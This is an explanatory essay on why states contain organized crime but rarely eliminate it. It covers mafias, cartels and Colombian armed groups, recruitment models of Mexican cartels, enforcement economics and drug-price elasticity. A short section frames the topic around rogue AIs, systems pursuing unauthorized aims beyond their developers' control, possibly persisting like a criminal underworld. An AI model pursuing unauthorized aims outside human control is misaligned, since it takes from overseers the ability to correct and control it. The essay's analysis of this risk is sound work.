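# Why States Contain Organized Crime but Rarely Eliminate It, and Whether a Rogue-AI Underworld Could Be Tolerated

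## What organized crime is, and what it means to contain or eliminate it

Organized crime is the business of lasting groups that earn money from illegal goods, extortion or protection and use violence to back their dealings. Almost every country has some. In *The political economy of organized crime*, Skaperdas (2001) could think of only the Vatican as a possible exception. Governments have far more soldiers, police and money than any criminal group, and they have jailed or killed many criminal leaders. Yet the Sicilian Mafia has lasted for more than 150 years, and Colombia's armed groups nearly doubled in size between 2022 and 2026. Most states achieve containment, meaning enforcement that keeps criminal power below some level without removing it.

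### Kinds of criminal group

The United Nations convention on organized crime does not define the term. *Defining organized crime*, by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), explains that this is because the features of organized crime differ from case to case and change over time. The convention instead defines an "organized criminal group" as three or more people in a structured group that exists for some time and acts together to commit at least one serious crime for material gain. This definition is broad, and Reuter and Paoli (2020) note in *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* that some official definitions would include even three men selling cannabis.

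Sorting criminal groups by what they do is more useful. *Production, Trade and Governance* (Varese, 2025) separates making illegal goods, moving them, and governing, which means deciding who may produce or trade and settling the disputes that follow.

A mafia governs by selling and imposing protection. For a fee, it keeps thieves away from a shop or makes sure that a buyer pays what he owes. A shopkeeper who refuses may find that the mafia is a greater danger to him than the thieves. Reuter and Paoli take five groups as the standard examples: the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. All five have lasted at least a century and have had thousands of members at a time, with formal ranks and rules. They claim authority over people who never joined, and they have often shared power with local officials.

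A trafficking organization moves goods. It needs contacts among producers and buyers but doesn't need to control the places in between, and several groups can use the same route. Varese therefore expects traffickers to use less violence than groups that govern. The big Latin American traffickers don't fit this pattern well, because several of them also fought for territory and took up extortion. Journalists and officials call them cartels, which in common usage just means large drug-trafficking syndicates. In economics, a cartel is a set of firms that fix prices, and Reuter and Paoli found no evidence that the Colombian traffickers could do that.

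Street gangs are usually smaller and younger and belong to a neighborhood. Many sell drugs there, and some later police the residents. Inmates in São Paulo formed a prison gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), to protect themselves. It now partly controls drug markets and runs its own system of justice in parts of Brazil. Of the Latin American groups that Reuter and Paoli examined, the PCC comes closest to being a new mafia.

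An insurgency wants to replace the state or break away from it. It may live off drugs and extortion as a cartel does, so the difference lies in its aims, which are hard to prove. The Colombian armed forces avoid the question by putting the National Liberation Army (ELN), a left-wing guerrilla force, in the same class as the Gulf Clan, the country's dominant criminal organization. According to EUAA's *Main armed and criminal groups*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency, the state accepts that groups in this class can control territory but does not recognize them as political.

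### Three cases

The Sicilian Mafia goes back at least to the unification of Italy in 1861. Murphy and Vanin (2022), in *Organised crime, state and the legitimate monopoly of violence*, write that the new state could enforce very little in Sicily and that landlords feared peasant revolts. Former guards of feudal lords and former soldiers of the Bourbon kingdom were looking for employers, and mafia bosses recruited them into a protection racket. In 1992 the Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the magistrates who had led the state's campaign against it. Reuter and Tonry (2020) trace antimafia laws of unprecedented severity and a long run of prosecutions to those murders. The laws and prosecutions weakened the Mafia but did not eliminate it.

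Mexico's cartels include Sinaloa, whose roots predate the Second World War, and newer groups such as the Zetas, founded in the late 1990s by deserters from elite military units. For most of the twentieth century, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico at every level. By Reuter and Paoli's account, its corrupt relationship with about five syndicates held violence down. This arrangement decayed as the PRI lost elections. In late 2006, President Felipe Calderón sent in the army. By one count that Reuter and Paoli cite, the five main groups of 2006 had become 80 by 2011, and the national homicide rate rose from 8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to about 25 in 2018.

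Two syndicates, named after the cities of Medellín and Cali, dominated Colombia's cocaine trade in the 1980s. The Medellín syndicate, under Pablo Escobar, fought the state with assassinations and killed the leading presidential candidate in 1989, while the Cali syndicate preferred bribes. Both were gone by 1995. Small trafficking gangs took over, followed by right-wing paramilitaries and then by criminal bands that grew out of the paramilitaries. One of these bands, the Gulf Clan (Clan del Golfo), is now the country's largest armed group. *Anatomía del Clan del Golfo y su negociación en Catar* (2026), a study by the Colombian research foundation Ideas para la Paz (FIP), likens it to a criminal holding company. In February 2026 the group was negotiating its demobilization in Qatar with the Colombian government.

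### The state's monopoly and the gaps in it

The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organization that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in enforcing its order. Legitimacy is the important part, because muggers also use force but nobody thinks they have a right to it. A mafia that collects fees and settles quarrels seeks the same position as the state, and some residents accept it in that role. The historian Charles Tilly called war making and state making the largest protection rackets of all. Murphy and Vanin see some truth in this, but they note that a state usually cannot exclude a citizen from its protection, while a criminal protector serves only those who pay. Thieves then target people who have not paid, which increases demand for the racket's protection.

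Skaperdas argues that organized crime grows in power vacuums, meaning places or trades in which nobody with authority protects property or enforces agreements. Some vacuums result from geographic distance. No government has had much control over the Amazon jungle, and landlords' armies, traffickers and guerrillas have fought over it. Social distance can have the same effect, as in poor districts whose residents see the police as indifferent or hostile. Political collapse also creates power vacuums. Russia after the end of the Soviet Union is the main modern case, and Sicily after unification is an older one.

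Prohibition leaves a market without legal enforcement, even in a country that is otherwise well governed. Skaperdas illustrates this with the cocaine trade. A Peruvian farmer who sells coca leaf cannot sue a buyer who fails to pay. Processors have to buy chemicals, rent a building and borrow money without a contract that a court would enforce. No commercial insurer will cover shippers against the loss of a cargo worth tens of millions of dollars. At each step, someone has to make credible threats to enforce agreements or protect goods.

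One enforcer can protect a whole area more cheaply than several can, just as a guard watching one house can watch the next with little extra effort. So each gang tends toward a local monopoly. Rivals fight for the territory instead of offering customers lower prices, and the more rivals there are, the more money and labor go into fighting. Skaperdas concludes that competition, which usually helps customers, makes them worse off in the protection business.

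This reasoning can become circular, because wherever a mafia appears, one can say afterwards that there must have been a vacuum. Murphy and Vanin report two studies that avoid this problem. Buonanno and colleagues studied sulphur, which was worth almost nothing in Sicily until the Industrial Revolution created demand for it. By 1900 the island supplied more than 80 percent of the world market. Only some districts had deposits, and the early Mafia spread more in those. Acemoglu and colleagues found something similar with the drought of 1893, which set off peasant protests and drove landlords to the Mafia for help. These results support the idea that demand for protection in a weak state attracts mafias. They are much weaker evidence about which people manage to organize a racket. Varese adds that criminal governance also appears inside strong states, for example in neighborhoods of Marseille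 and Nottingham, and sometimes fails to appear where there is demand for it.

### Containment and elimination

Skaperdas does not expect the vacuums to close, because some goods will always be illegal and some communities will always distrust the police. The fight against organized crime therefore resembles the Dutch struggle against the sea, in which people keep building dikes and never finish. Containment in this sense is a balance between the recruits that criminal groups gain and the members they lose. A 2012 commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute, argued that governments that reduce the violence around illegal trades often cannot eliminate organized crime, but can weaken it until it is a matter for the police and no longer a threat to national security.

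Elimination can mean the end of a named group, an illegal market, or all organized crime in a place. Politicians who promise it rarely specify which, and a state can achieve one without achieving the others. Colombia eliminated the Medellín and Cali cartels. By 1995 their leaders were dead or in prison, and nobody of Escobar's stature replaced them, but the cocaine market continued. Reuter and Paoli describe only a temporary interruption in the flow to the United States, after which many small enterprises pooled their cocaine into shipments of several tons. In 2016, 92 percent of the cocaine samples that authorities seized in the continental United States came from Colombia.

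An illegal market can also shrink while a group that profited from it survives. When the United States repealed the prohibition of alcohol in 1933, it removed most of the reason for an illegal market in drink. The American Mafia had grown fast on that market, but by then it controlled many labor unions, and it used them to get into construction, fur manufacturing and other trades.

### Measuring criminal power

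Containment implies a ceiling on criminal power, above which the state's response normally pushes it back down. Telling whether a group is near that ceiling requires measuring its power. The usual measures are members, revenue, territory, homicides and hold over officials, and they often give conflicting results.

Member counts look the most solid. El País' *Esta es la cifra de integrantes de grupos armados en Colombia* (2026) reports that FIP counted 28,802 people in Colombian armed groups in July 2026, up from 15,120 in December 2022. The 2026 total includes 10,268 in the Gulf Clan, 7,123 in the ELN, and 10,424 in dissident factions of the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. So a large part of the total belongs to groups with an insurgent past or present.

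It is also unclear who counts as a member. According to EUAA's *Colombian paramilitary successor groups*, the Gulf Clan's leaders directly control only about a third of its local cells, and the rest are local gangs that operate under its name. In the late 1980s, the US Drug Enforcement Administration put the Medellín and Cali cartels at about 24,000 people, while one scholar cited by Reuter and Paoli thought Escobar's own group had not many more than 50. Escobar hired gunmen from Medellín's street gangs when he needed them, so counting only his core group would have badly understated the force available to him.

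Revenue estimates vary even more. Official figures for the Mexican cartels are regularly in the tens of billions of dollars a year, but Reuter and Paoli consider the low billions more realistic. Revenue is hard to estimate largely because drugs gain most of their value in transit. Varese gives 2019 prices of $1,500 for a kilo of cocaine in Colombia and $69,000 in the United States, so an estimate depends heavily on who owned the cargo at each point. Money is also only loosely related to power over other people. A smuggler can get rich without giving orders to anyone outside the business, while a neighborhood gang with modest income may decide who can open a shop.

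Territory comes closer to what worries governments. Semana's *Exclusivo* (2026), an article in a Colombian news magazine, disclosed a secret military report according to which criminal groups occupy 420,000 square kilometers. The magazine calls this half the country, but it is about 37 percent of Colombia's 1.14 million square kilometers of land. The British government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) places the groups' control and influence mainly in rural areas near borders and coasts, where few people live. A map of occupied land therefore exaggerates their hold on the population. It also does not show the power of a group that works through bribes in the capital.

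Homicides are easier to count, and governments like to cite them when they fall. *Intentional Homicides Fell 50 Percent Between September 2024 and October 2026* (Sánchez Jiménez and Olivares Alonso, 2026) reports the Mexican government's latest figure. In September the government and its party had claimed 53 percent, and *Mexico Says Homicides Fell 53% Under Sheinbaum. What the Figure Leaves Out* (Cruz, 2026) describes what that number omits. A general weakness of homicide statistics is that they miss victims whose bodies are not found. Mexico's government estimated in 2020 that 60,000 people had disappeared since 2007, and most were presumably murdered and buried in hidden graves.

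The larger weakness is that a powerful group may not need to kill much. Americas Quarterly's *Mexico’s Homicides Are Falling, but a Broader Violence Crisis Persists* (2026) accepts that murder rates are down but calls extortion rampant. Killings can even fall while extortion rises, because a gang that has beaten its rivals has less fighting to do and can extort more people. Shopkeepers who believe its threats pay without anyone getting hurt. Brookings noted that the yakuza dominated Japan's construction business with far less violence than Latin American groups use.

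The remaining measure is the hold over officials, which may matter most but is the hardest for outsiders to see. What they know comes from scandals. After the Cali cartel's money turned up in the 1994 Colombian elections, twelve legislators went to prison. How many had taken money is uncertain. Skaperdas gives the campaign manager's figure as more than 70 members of Congress, while Reuter and Paoli give insiders' estimates as at least 70 *percent* of them. Corruption can also make the other measures misleading. In 1996 Mexico appointed General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo to lead its war on drugs, partly because of several big drug busts. He turned out to be on the payroll of the Juárez cartel, and the busts had hit its rivals in Tijuana.

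### The comparison with AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developer and operator did not authorize, outside their control. People who think about such systems tend to picture either humans shutting all of them down or the systems taking over. Organized crime interests writers on AI risk because it is a long-running example of a third outcome, in which hostile groups survive for generations under a stronger state that does not eliminate them. Whether rogue AIs could end up in the same position depends on why organized crime is so stable, which has much to do with the state's ability to jail, frighten or buy off the people involved.

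## Containment as a balance between recruitment and removal

A criminal group is in equilibrium when as many people join it as leave it, so its size stays the same. The equilibrium is stable if the group returns to that size after a disturbance. Suppose the police jail a fifth of a gang's members in one sweep. The old size was a stable equilibrium if the gang recruits enough people to return to it within a few years, but not if the gang keeps shrinking after the sweep. Steady numbers alone are weak evidence of stability, since the group may not have been disturbed yet.

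When a criminal group's size is near a stable equilibrium, an occasional crackdown has no lasting effect on it. Only a permanent change in how fast people join or leave will change the group's long-run size.

### A model of Mexico's cartels

Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on this balance. They wanted to know how the cartels could lose thousands of members a year to rivals and prisons and still grow. In their model, which appeared in the journal *Science*, each cartel has one inflow of people and three outflows. If cartel i has Cᵢ members and all cartels together have C, then

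change in Cᵢ per week = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θCᵢ Σⱼ SᵢⱼCⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The first term is recruitment. Members bring in new members at a fixed rate ρ, so a cartel twice as large recruits twice as many people. The second is incapacitation, meaning arrest and imprisonment. The police jail a fixed number η of cartel members, about 110 a week nationwide, divided among the cartels in proportion to their size. The third is conflict. A cartel loses more people when it and its rivals are larger. The weight Sᵢⱼ is higher if the two cartels fight in more of Mexico's states, and lower if cartel i has more allies. The last is saturation, meaning dropouts and internal disputes. It grows with the square of the cartel's size, so it matters mainly in large cartels and keeps them from growing forever.

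Police capacity is fixed in this model, so a member's risk of prison falls as the cartels grow. By the paper's estimates, the cartels lost 5,700 people to prison each year from 2012 to 2021. That was 4.9 percent of their members at the start and 3.4 percent at the end.

Nobody has a list of cartel members, so the study estimated the cartels' sizes from their losses. It used official figures on homicides, missing people and imprisonment, and a list of 150 cartels with their alliances and rivalries in 2020, which Mexican researchers had compiled from newspapers and crime blogs. Cartels also kill relatives and bystanders, and most people who go to prison have no link to cartels, so the study assumed that only 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the people sent to prison were cartel members. It then searched for the sizes and rates that best reproduced these losses.

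The cartels had an estimated 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. In 2021 they recruited about 19,000 people, lost 6,500 in fights with each other and 5,700 to prison, and grew by about 7,000 members overall.

The cartels recruited about 19,000 people a year, or about 370 a week. They lost about 230 a week to death and prison, and were growing. Journalists most often quote the result that the cartels need 350 to 370 recruits a week to avoid collapse, but that range is better understood as an estimate of how many people the cartels recruit than as the minimum they need to survive.

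The authors also projected what would happen by 2027 under different policies:

| Policy from 2022 | Cartel deaths per week | Cartel members |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | +26% |
| Twice as many members jailed | +8% | +6% |
| Half the recruitment rate | −25% | −11% |

From this they conclude that more arrests lead to more killings and more cartel members. That is true only in comparison with 2022, because doubling arrests would prevent most of the growth projected under current policy. The two interventions also differ in size. Halving recruitment would have kept about 9,600 people out of the cartels in 2021, while doubling arrests would have removed 5,700 more members than were actually arrested.

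### Objections to the model

In the same issue of *Science*, the drug policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) welcomed the model as a first systematic estimate but doubted that it could establish the number of cartel members. The same equation would fit cartels twice as large if 20 percent of the dead and 10 percent of the prisoners belonged to cartels. Prieto-Curiel and his coauthors varied the assumed shares by only about a fifth in either direction, which helps explain why their range is so narrow.

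In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, the mathematician Rojas (2023) adds that one can infer only the number of recruits from the losses, and that this number is the recruitment rate multiplied by the number of members. A thousand recruits could come from 100,000 members at 1 percent or from 50,000 members at 2 percent. He also counts 22,350 conflict weights in the model, all based on patchy news reports and a formula that the modelers chose.

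These two criticisms affect the policy projections differently. If both assumed shares are half their true values, the estimated size of every cartel doubles, but the percentages in the table stay the same. If the cartels instead have fewer members and faster turnover, as Rojas thinks possible, halving recruitment would shrink them faster than the table shows. Rojas also asks why Mexico should have to choose between the two policies. In the model, halving recruitment and doubling arrests together works better than either alone, which contradicts "the only way" in the paper's title.

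Another objection, from Caulkins and colleagues, is that recruitment is a business decision, so cartel leaders who run short of workers can raise pay. Americans spent about $150 billion on illegal drugs in 2016. A 1 percent price increase would bring in another $1.5 billion, or more than $8,500 for each of 175,000 cartel members, which is almost Mexico's average income per person. The researchers know of no case in which traffickers passed up a very profitable market because they couldn't find enough ordinary workers.

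Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues (2025) address this objection in *Reducing Cartel Violence*. In their model, if the government doubled its social payments to potential recruits, from an average of $832 a year, and cartels raised wages to match, a cartel of 25,000 would make the most profit with 20,900 members. This result assumes that cartels can't pass the cost on to drug buyers, because competitors would take their business. But matching the increase for 175,000 members would cost the cartels only about $146 million a year, a tenth of the sum that Caulkins and colleagues had in mind. And since Mexican rivals would have to pay the higher wages too, competition among them would do little to hold prices down. The objection therefore still largely holds.

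Prieto-Curiel concedes that the data to validate the number of cartel members will never exist. In a 2026 podcast interview with Zissis, *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, he defended the estimate of 350 recruits a week by arguing that the cartels would have collapsed with fewer recruits, and that Mexico would have recorded more violence with more. Rojas's criticism also applies to this argument, because Prieto-Curiel treats the size of the cartels as known.

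### The threshold and the ceiling

A simpler equation shows how such a balance behaves. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real group. Let C be the number of members, and let

yearly growth = rC − aC − sC²

where r is the number of recruits per member per year, a is the share of members whom the state removes each year, and s is the strength of saturation. Take r = 0.30 and s = 0.000001. Growth is zero when C = (r − a)/s, so at a = 0.10 the group settles at 200,000 members. There it recruits 60,000 people a year, loses 20,000 to the state and loses 40,000 to saturation. This equilibrium is stable. If a sweep cuts the group to 160,000, it starts to grow by 6,400 a year, and if it swells to 240,000, it starts to shrink by 9,600 a year.

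At a = 0.20, the group settles at 100,000 members. The state still removes 20,000 people a year, because it takes twice the share from half as many members, so arrest numbers would show no improvement. The group disappears only when a reaches r, where the state removes members as fast as they can recruit new ones.

Real police forces have limited officers, courts and prison cells, so they can't keep removing the same share of a group as it grows, as the model has assumed so far. Suppose a = 0.32, which is more than r and would eliminate the group without such limits, but the police can remove at most 16,000 people a year. A group of 60,000 recruits 18,000 people, loses 16,000 to the police and 3,600 to saturation, and so shrinks by 1,600. A group of 80,000 recruits 24,000, loses 16,000 and 6,400, and so grows by 1,600. The threshold is about 69,000 members, below which a group dies out and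 above which it grows to about 231,000. Containment can therefore fail once a group passes the threshold, even if the police work as hard as before.

Such a failure is hard to undo. The police would have to remove more than 22,500 people a year to make the large group unsustainable, and just above that number its decline would take more than a century. Even at 30,000 removals a year, they would need about 18 years to shrink the group from 231,000 people to below 69,000, where removing 16,000 a year is enough again.

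Prieto-Curiel and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for a single cartel that faces police with a fixed capacity. The cartel can sustain itself only if its recruitment rate, ρ, exceeds 2√(ηω). If ρ is 10 percent above that threshold, the police must jail at least 21 percent more people to dismantle the cartel.

In these equations, saturation eventually stops a large group from growing. A ceiling on criminal power works differently, because the state increases its effort when a group becomes too powerful, as Italy did after the Mafia murdered Falcone and Borsellino. In the illustration, suppose the state removes 10 percent of the members each year while the group is smaller than 120,000, and 25 percent when it is larger. The group then grows below 120,000 and shrinks above it, so it stays near 120,000 instead of reaching 200,000. But to hold it there, the state must keep enough spare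 capacity in normal times to remove 30,000 people a year when necessary. If it can remove only 16,000, the group grows past the ceiling.

### Whether the remaining crime is a choice

Why would a state with spare capacity leave a criminal group alone below the ceiling? The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the classic answer, which is that enforcement costs money too. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted" and looked for the level of enforcement that makes the total loss to society as small as possible. With K for the cost of police and courts, his formula for the loss is

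L = D(O) + K(p, O) + bpfO

O is the number of offenses, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. p is the probability of conviction, and f is the cost of the punishment to the offender. The factor b converts f into a cost to society. b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

A government could set p close to 1 and deter nearly everyone, but it would need an enormous number of police. In Becker's model, it therefore raises p only while the savings from fewer offenses exceed the added cost. If another team of detectives costs $1 million and prevents $2 million in harm, the government should hire it. Each new team usually has less harm left to prevent, so the government should stop when the next $1 million would prevent only $1 million in harm. It has in effect chosen to leave the crime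 that remains at that point.

This argument works best for separate offenses such as burglaries. For a group that recruits, the benefit of enforcement can jump once enforcement passes a threshold. In the illustration, if the police raise their limit from 16,000 to 22,000 removals a year, the large group shrinks from 231,000 to about 172,000 and stays there. With a somewhat higher limit, it would eventually disappear. A government that judged each small increase by its immediate results might stop just before elimination becomes possible.

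Mexico also seems to spend much less than Becker's rule would recommend. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the largest cartel costs the country $19.1 billion a year, while the government spends about $1.1 billion fighting it. These totals don't show what another dollar would achieve, so the researchers calculated the spending plan with the lowest total cost over time. Under that plan, security spending against the two largest cartels would start at about seven times the present level and rise to about 16 times within a decade. Killings between the two cartels would fall by 90 percent in a little over eight years. Yet the plan would lower the total cost over 30 years by only 11 percent, and that estimate leaves out weak courts and the difficulty of spending so much money well. A president has little reason to adopt a plan that requires spending now for benefits that mostly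 arrive under a successor.

A less charitable explanation is that officials profit from the balance. A politician who takes bribes from a cartel loses income if the cartel disappears, or if it becomes so violent that the public demands a crackdown. The best support comes from Mexico under the PRI, whose corrupt arrangement with the cartels is usually used to explain the lower violence of those years. Caulkins and colleagues note that most of the drugs bound for the United States already passed through Mexico before 2007, when the country had a third as many killings as in 2020. Rojas sees a later form of tolerance in the policy of leaving cartels alone as long as they don't attack the army or kill too many civilians, though he doesn't accuse anyone of taking money for it.

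Both explanations predict that some crime will remain, so its survival doesn't favor either one. They differ on which groups the police will target. Under Becker's rule, the police concentrate on the groups where their spending prevents the most harm. Corrupt officials protect whoever pays them and go after their rivals, as General Gutiérrez Rebollo did for the Juárez cartel. His case shows that this happens, but one case is poor evidence of how often. Low spending is also ambiguous evidence. Mexico spent 0.63 percent of its national income on justice and domestic security in 2021, about a quarter of what other Latin American countries spent, but this could result from corruption, short-sighted politics or a reluctance to raise taxes.

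### Growth and the idea of equilibrium

If Mexico's cartels were close to a stable equilibrium, their growth should be slowing, but the 2023 estimates show it speeding up. The cartels gained 4,600 members in 2012 and 7,900 in 2021, and grew every year in between. These figures come from a model, but recorded homicides also rose, from fewer than 9,000 in 2007 to nearly 36,000 in 2021. Colombia's armed groups have kept growing too, by FIP's count. Caulkins and colleagues describe the drug markets as "in fragile equilibria, if in equilibria at all".

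Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested stability in their 2025 model by tripling the killings between the two largest cartels for six months, much as happened in Sinaloa in 2024 after the arrest of the cartel leader Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada. Each cartel shrank by about 1.5 percent and recovered within a couple of years. Even after six months of 20 or 30 times as much violence, both could still recover. For this test, however, the researchers assumed that the cartels started at a stable size. In their main projection, both cartels keep growing under current spending. Growth eventually stops because the model caps each cartel at 50,000 members, about twice its present size, and there are no data on the real limit.

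Cartel growth could still be consistent with equilibrium if the equilibrium has moved. Cheaper guns, new drugs or weaker police would raise the size at which a cartel settles, and the cartel would grow toward it. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit any trend after the fact. Testing it would require measuring the change in guns, drugs or policing first and predicting the growth from it.

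Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that he believes Mexico's cartels are still growing, even though the official homicide count has fallen sharply since 2024. He doubts that the fall means they are shrinking, because reports of extortion and missing people have risen at the same time and everyone from street police to the president wants the murder count to be low. In Colombia, armed groups have grown even though the government now spends about four times as large a share of national income on domestic security as it once did, and violence is about two-thirds lower than in 1990. A state can therefore keep killings down for decades without stopping armed groups from growing.

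## Why demand for prohibited goods replaces arrested suppliers

After the police arrest a cocaine dealer, his customers still want cocaine. With fewer sellers left, the price rises and selling becomes more profitable. Rivals expand or newcomers start selling until the price falls to a level that only just compensates them for the work and the risk. How much customers spend in total depends on how much they cut back when the price rises.

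### Price elasticity and spending on drugs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand is inelastic if this number is between 0 and −1, because purchases then change by a smaller percentage than the price, and elastic if it is below −1.

If the elasticity ε is the same at every price P, purchases are proportional to P^ε, and total spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to P^(1+ε). Suppose enforcement raises the price by 20 percent. At an elasticity of −0.5, purchases fall to 1.2^(−0.5), or 91 percent of their old level, but spending rises to 1.2^(0.5), or 110 percent. At −1.5, purchases fall to 76 percent and spending falls to 91 percent.

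*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) analyzes the war on drugs by assuming that sellers compete, so that the price equals the full cost of supply, including the cost of evading the police and the risk of punishment. Users' spending then equals the value of the resources that go into supplying them. If demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement reduces drug use but draws more resources into the drug trade.

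This makes enforcement hard to justify in their model, even if policing costs nothing. At an elasticity of −0.5, cutting consumption benefits society only if the harm another gram does to other people is more than twice what its user would pay for it. They argue that a tax on legal drugs could reduce use by more, because the government keeps the tax money, while the effort smugglers put into hiding is wasted.

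The figure of −0.5 was their rough midpoint of the existing estimates, which they considered unreliable. Newer averages are closer to −1. Payne, Manning and colleagues (2020), in *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, reviewed 35 studies and found a mean of −0.84 for cocaine and −0.94 for heroin. A 20 percent price rise would then have these effects:

| Elasticity | Quantity | Total spending |
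|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −9% | +10% |
| −0.84 (cocaine average) | −14% | +3% |
| −0.94 (heroin average) | −16% | +1% |
| −1.5 | −24% | −9% |

At these averages, enforcement hardly changes traffickers' revenue. The case against enforcement also weakens, because at an elasticity of −0.84, the harm to others needs to be only about 1.2 times what the user would pay for enforcement to be worthwhile.

Even the direction of the effect on revenue is uncertain. Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cocaine range from −0.10 to −2.44, and some rely on what users said they would buy at hypothetical prices. The review also covers only the amounts that existing users buy, although a higher price may keep other people from using the drug at all. Saffer and Chaloupka (1995) included that effect in *The Demand for Illicit Drugs* and estimated elasticities of −0.72 to −1.10 for cocaine and −1.60 to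 −1.80 for heroin. If they are right, enforcement that raises the price of heroin reduces sellers' revenue.

Replacement doesn't depend on inelastic demand, however, which only adds to the revenue available to new sellers. Even at an elasticity of −1.5, the market keeps 91 percent of its revenue after the price rise, which is plenty to attract them.

### Charging for the risk of prison

In *Risks and Prices* (1986), the drug policy researchers Reuter and Kleiman treated enforcement as a business cost. A dealer who might go to prison or lose his goods charges more to compensate for that risk, much as a lawful business passes on a tax.

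Becker and colleagues put the same idea into a formula:

price = (c + A + pF)/(1 − p)

Here c is the cost of producing and delivering a gram if the drug were legal, A is the extra cost of working in secret, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the punishment expressed in money. Dividing by 1 − p spreads the cost of the shipments police confiscate over the successful ones.

Suppose a drug costs $20 a gram to supply in secret (c + A), and sellers face a 20 percent chance of being caught and a punishment as bad as losing $40 a gram. The price is then $35. Sellers break even on average, because those who escape earn $15 a gram and those who are caught lose $60. If the punishment alone rises to $68, the price rises by 20 percent to $42. Sellers still break even on average, but those who escape now earn $22 a gram, so harsher punishment increases the profits of the people who are best at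 evading it.

Prohibition seems to raise prices enormously. At Varese's 2019 prices, a kilo of cocaine costs 46 times as much in the United States as in Colombia, a markup that would be hard to explain for a legal crop product. Adding more enforcement to an existing prohibition seems to have a much smaller effect. Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain report in *Gangs and Crime Deterrence* that the US Drug Enforcement Administration grew from 1,470 special agents in 1973 to 4,561 in 2000. Drug convictions accounted for over 80 percent of the growth in the federal prison population between 1985 and 1995. Yet the price of cocaine fell from $500 a gram in 1980 to $100 in 1996.

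Prices could have fallen even if the extra enforcement raised suppliers' costs, because other costs may have fallen faster. The economists Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that tougher punishment since 1985 made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. At an elasticity of −0.84, even a 15 percent increase would have cut consumption by only about 11 percent.

Prices may have fallen partly because traffickers got better at their work and because a growing market spread the same number of police over more sellers. Some economists argue that enforcement itself can also make drugs cheaper. Poret (2003) modeled a market of wholesalers and resellers in which pressure on the wholesalers can increase consumption. Her model assumes a fixed number of wholesalers, so it cannot explain why traffickers became more numerous.

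Mansour and colleagues model a market in which the number of gangs can change. Three criminals first decide whether to work together or apart, and the resulting gangs then choose how much to sell. Under some conditions, tougher enforcement reduces a member's share of the large gang's profits by more than it reduces what he could earn in a smaller gang, so the large gang breaks up.

Suppose, for example, that the price is 100 − Q when gangs sell Q units in total, and that each unit costs 20. A single gang makes the most profit by selling 40 units at a price of 60. If tougher enforcement raises the cost to 30 and the gang stays together, it sells 35 units at 65, as the police would hope. If it splits into three competing gangs, they sell 52.5 units at 47.5, so the drug becomes cheaper even though each gang's costs have risen.

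This explanation applies only if a gang controlled the price to begin with. Becker and colleagues point out that a monopolist facing inelastic demand would keep raising the price until demand became elastic, because it could earn more by selling less. An elasticity of −0.5 is therefore evidence against a monopoly, as is Reuter and Paoli's failure to find price fixing by the Colombian traffickers. The explanation fits better where one gang controls a neighborhood's drug sales, as in a Chicago case that Mansour and colleagues cite.

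### Cocaine production, seizures and users

The cocaine market is larger than ever. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* estimates that 2024 production was a record 4,100 tons, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700. That is more than four times the 2014 level, grown on almost three times as much land. About 25 million people used cocaine in 2024, according to UNODC's *Long-term trends in cocaine use and related treatment*, compared with 17 million in 2013, according to ReliefWeb, a UN information service.

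Seizures are at a record too. *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds* (Palacios, 2026) reports that Colombia alone seized about 966 tons in 2024, roughly 40 percent of the world total. This implies that about 2,400 tons were seized worldwide, equal in weight to more than half of production. The true share is lower by an unknown amount, because the production figure is for pure cocaine and authorities rarely report the purity of what they seize.

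Seizures and production have also grown together, with a correlation of 0.95 from 2005 to 2024 in UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Police may be finding more cocaine simply because more is being made. South America, where traffickers can replace lost cocaine cheaply, accounted for 64 percent of the seized weight in 2024, up from 40 percent in 1998. At Varese's prices, a trafficker who loses a kilo in Colombia can buy another for about 2 percent of the US price.

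*Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025) examined enforcement and other shocks in six places and found no demonstrable lasting effect on the drug market in any of them. In one case, police infiltrated Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network that traffickers used in Belgium and the Netherlands. Seizures jumped, then fell back as traffickers adapted. The cases differ so much that it is hard to attribute the results to local conditions, but so few case studies could easily miss a moderate effect on prices or drug use.

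Demand alone doesn't explain the cocaine boom, because more buyers should have pushed prices up. Cyprus Mail (2026), citing the latest UN figures, reports that prices have dropped and purity has increased. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the amount available for consumption may have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, far more than the growth in users. Producers must have become willing to supply more cocaine at a given price.

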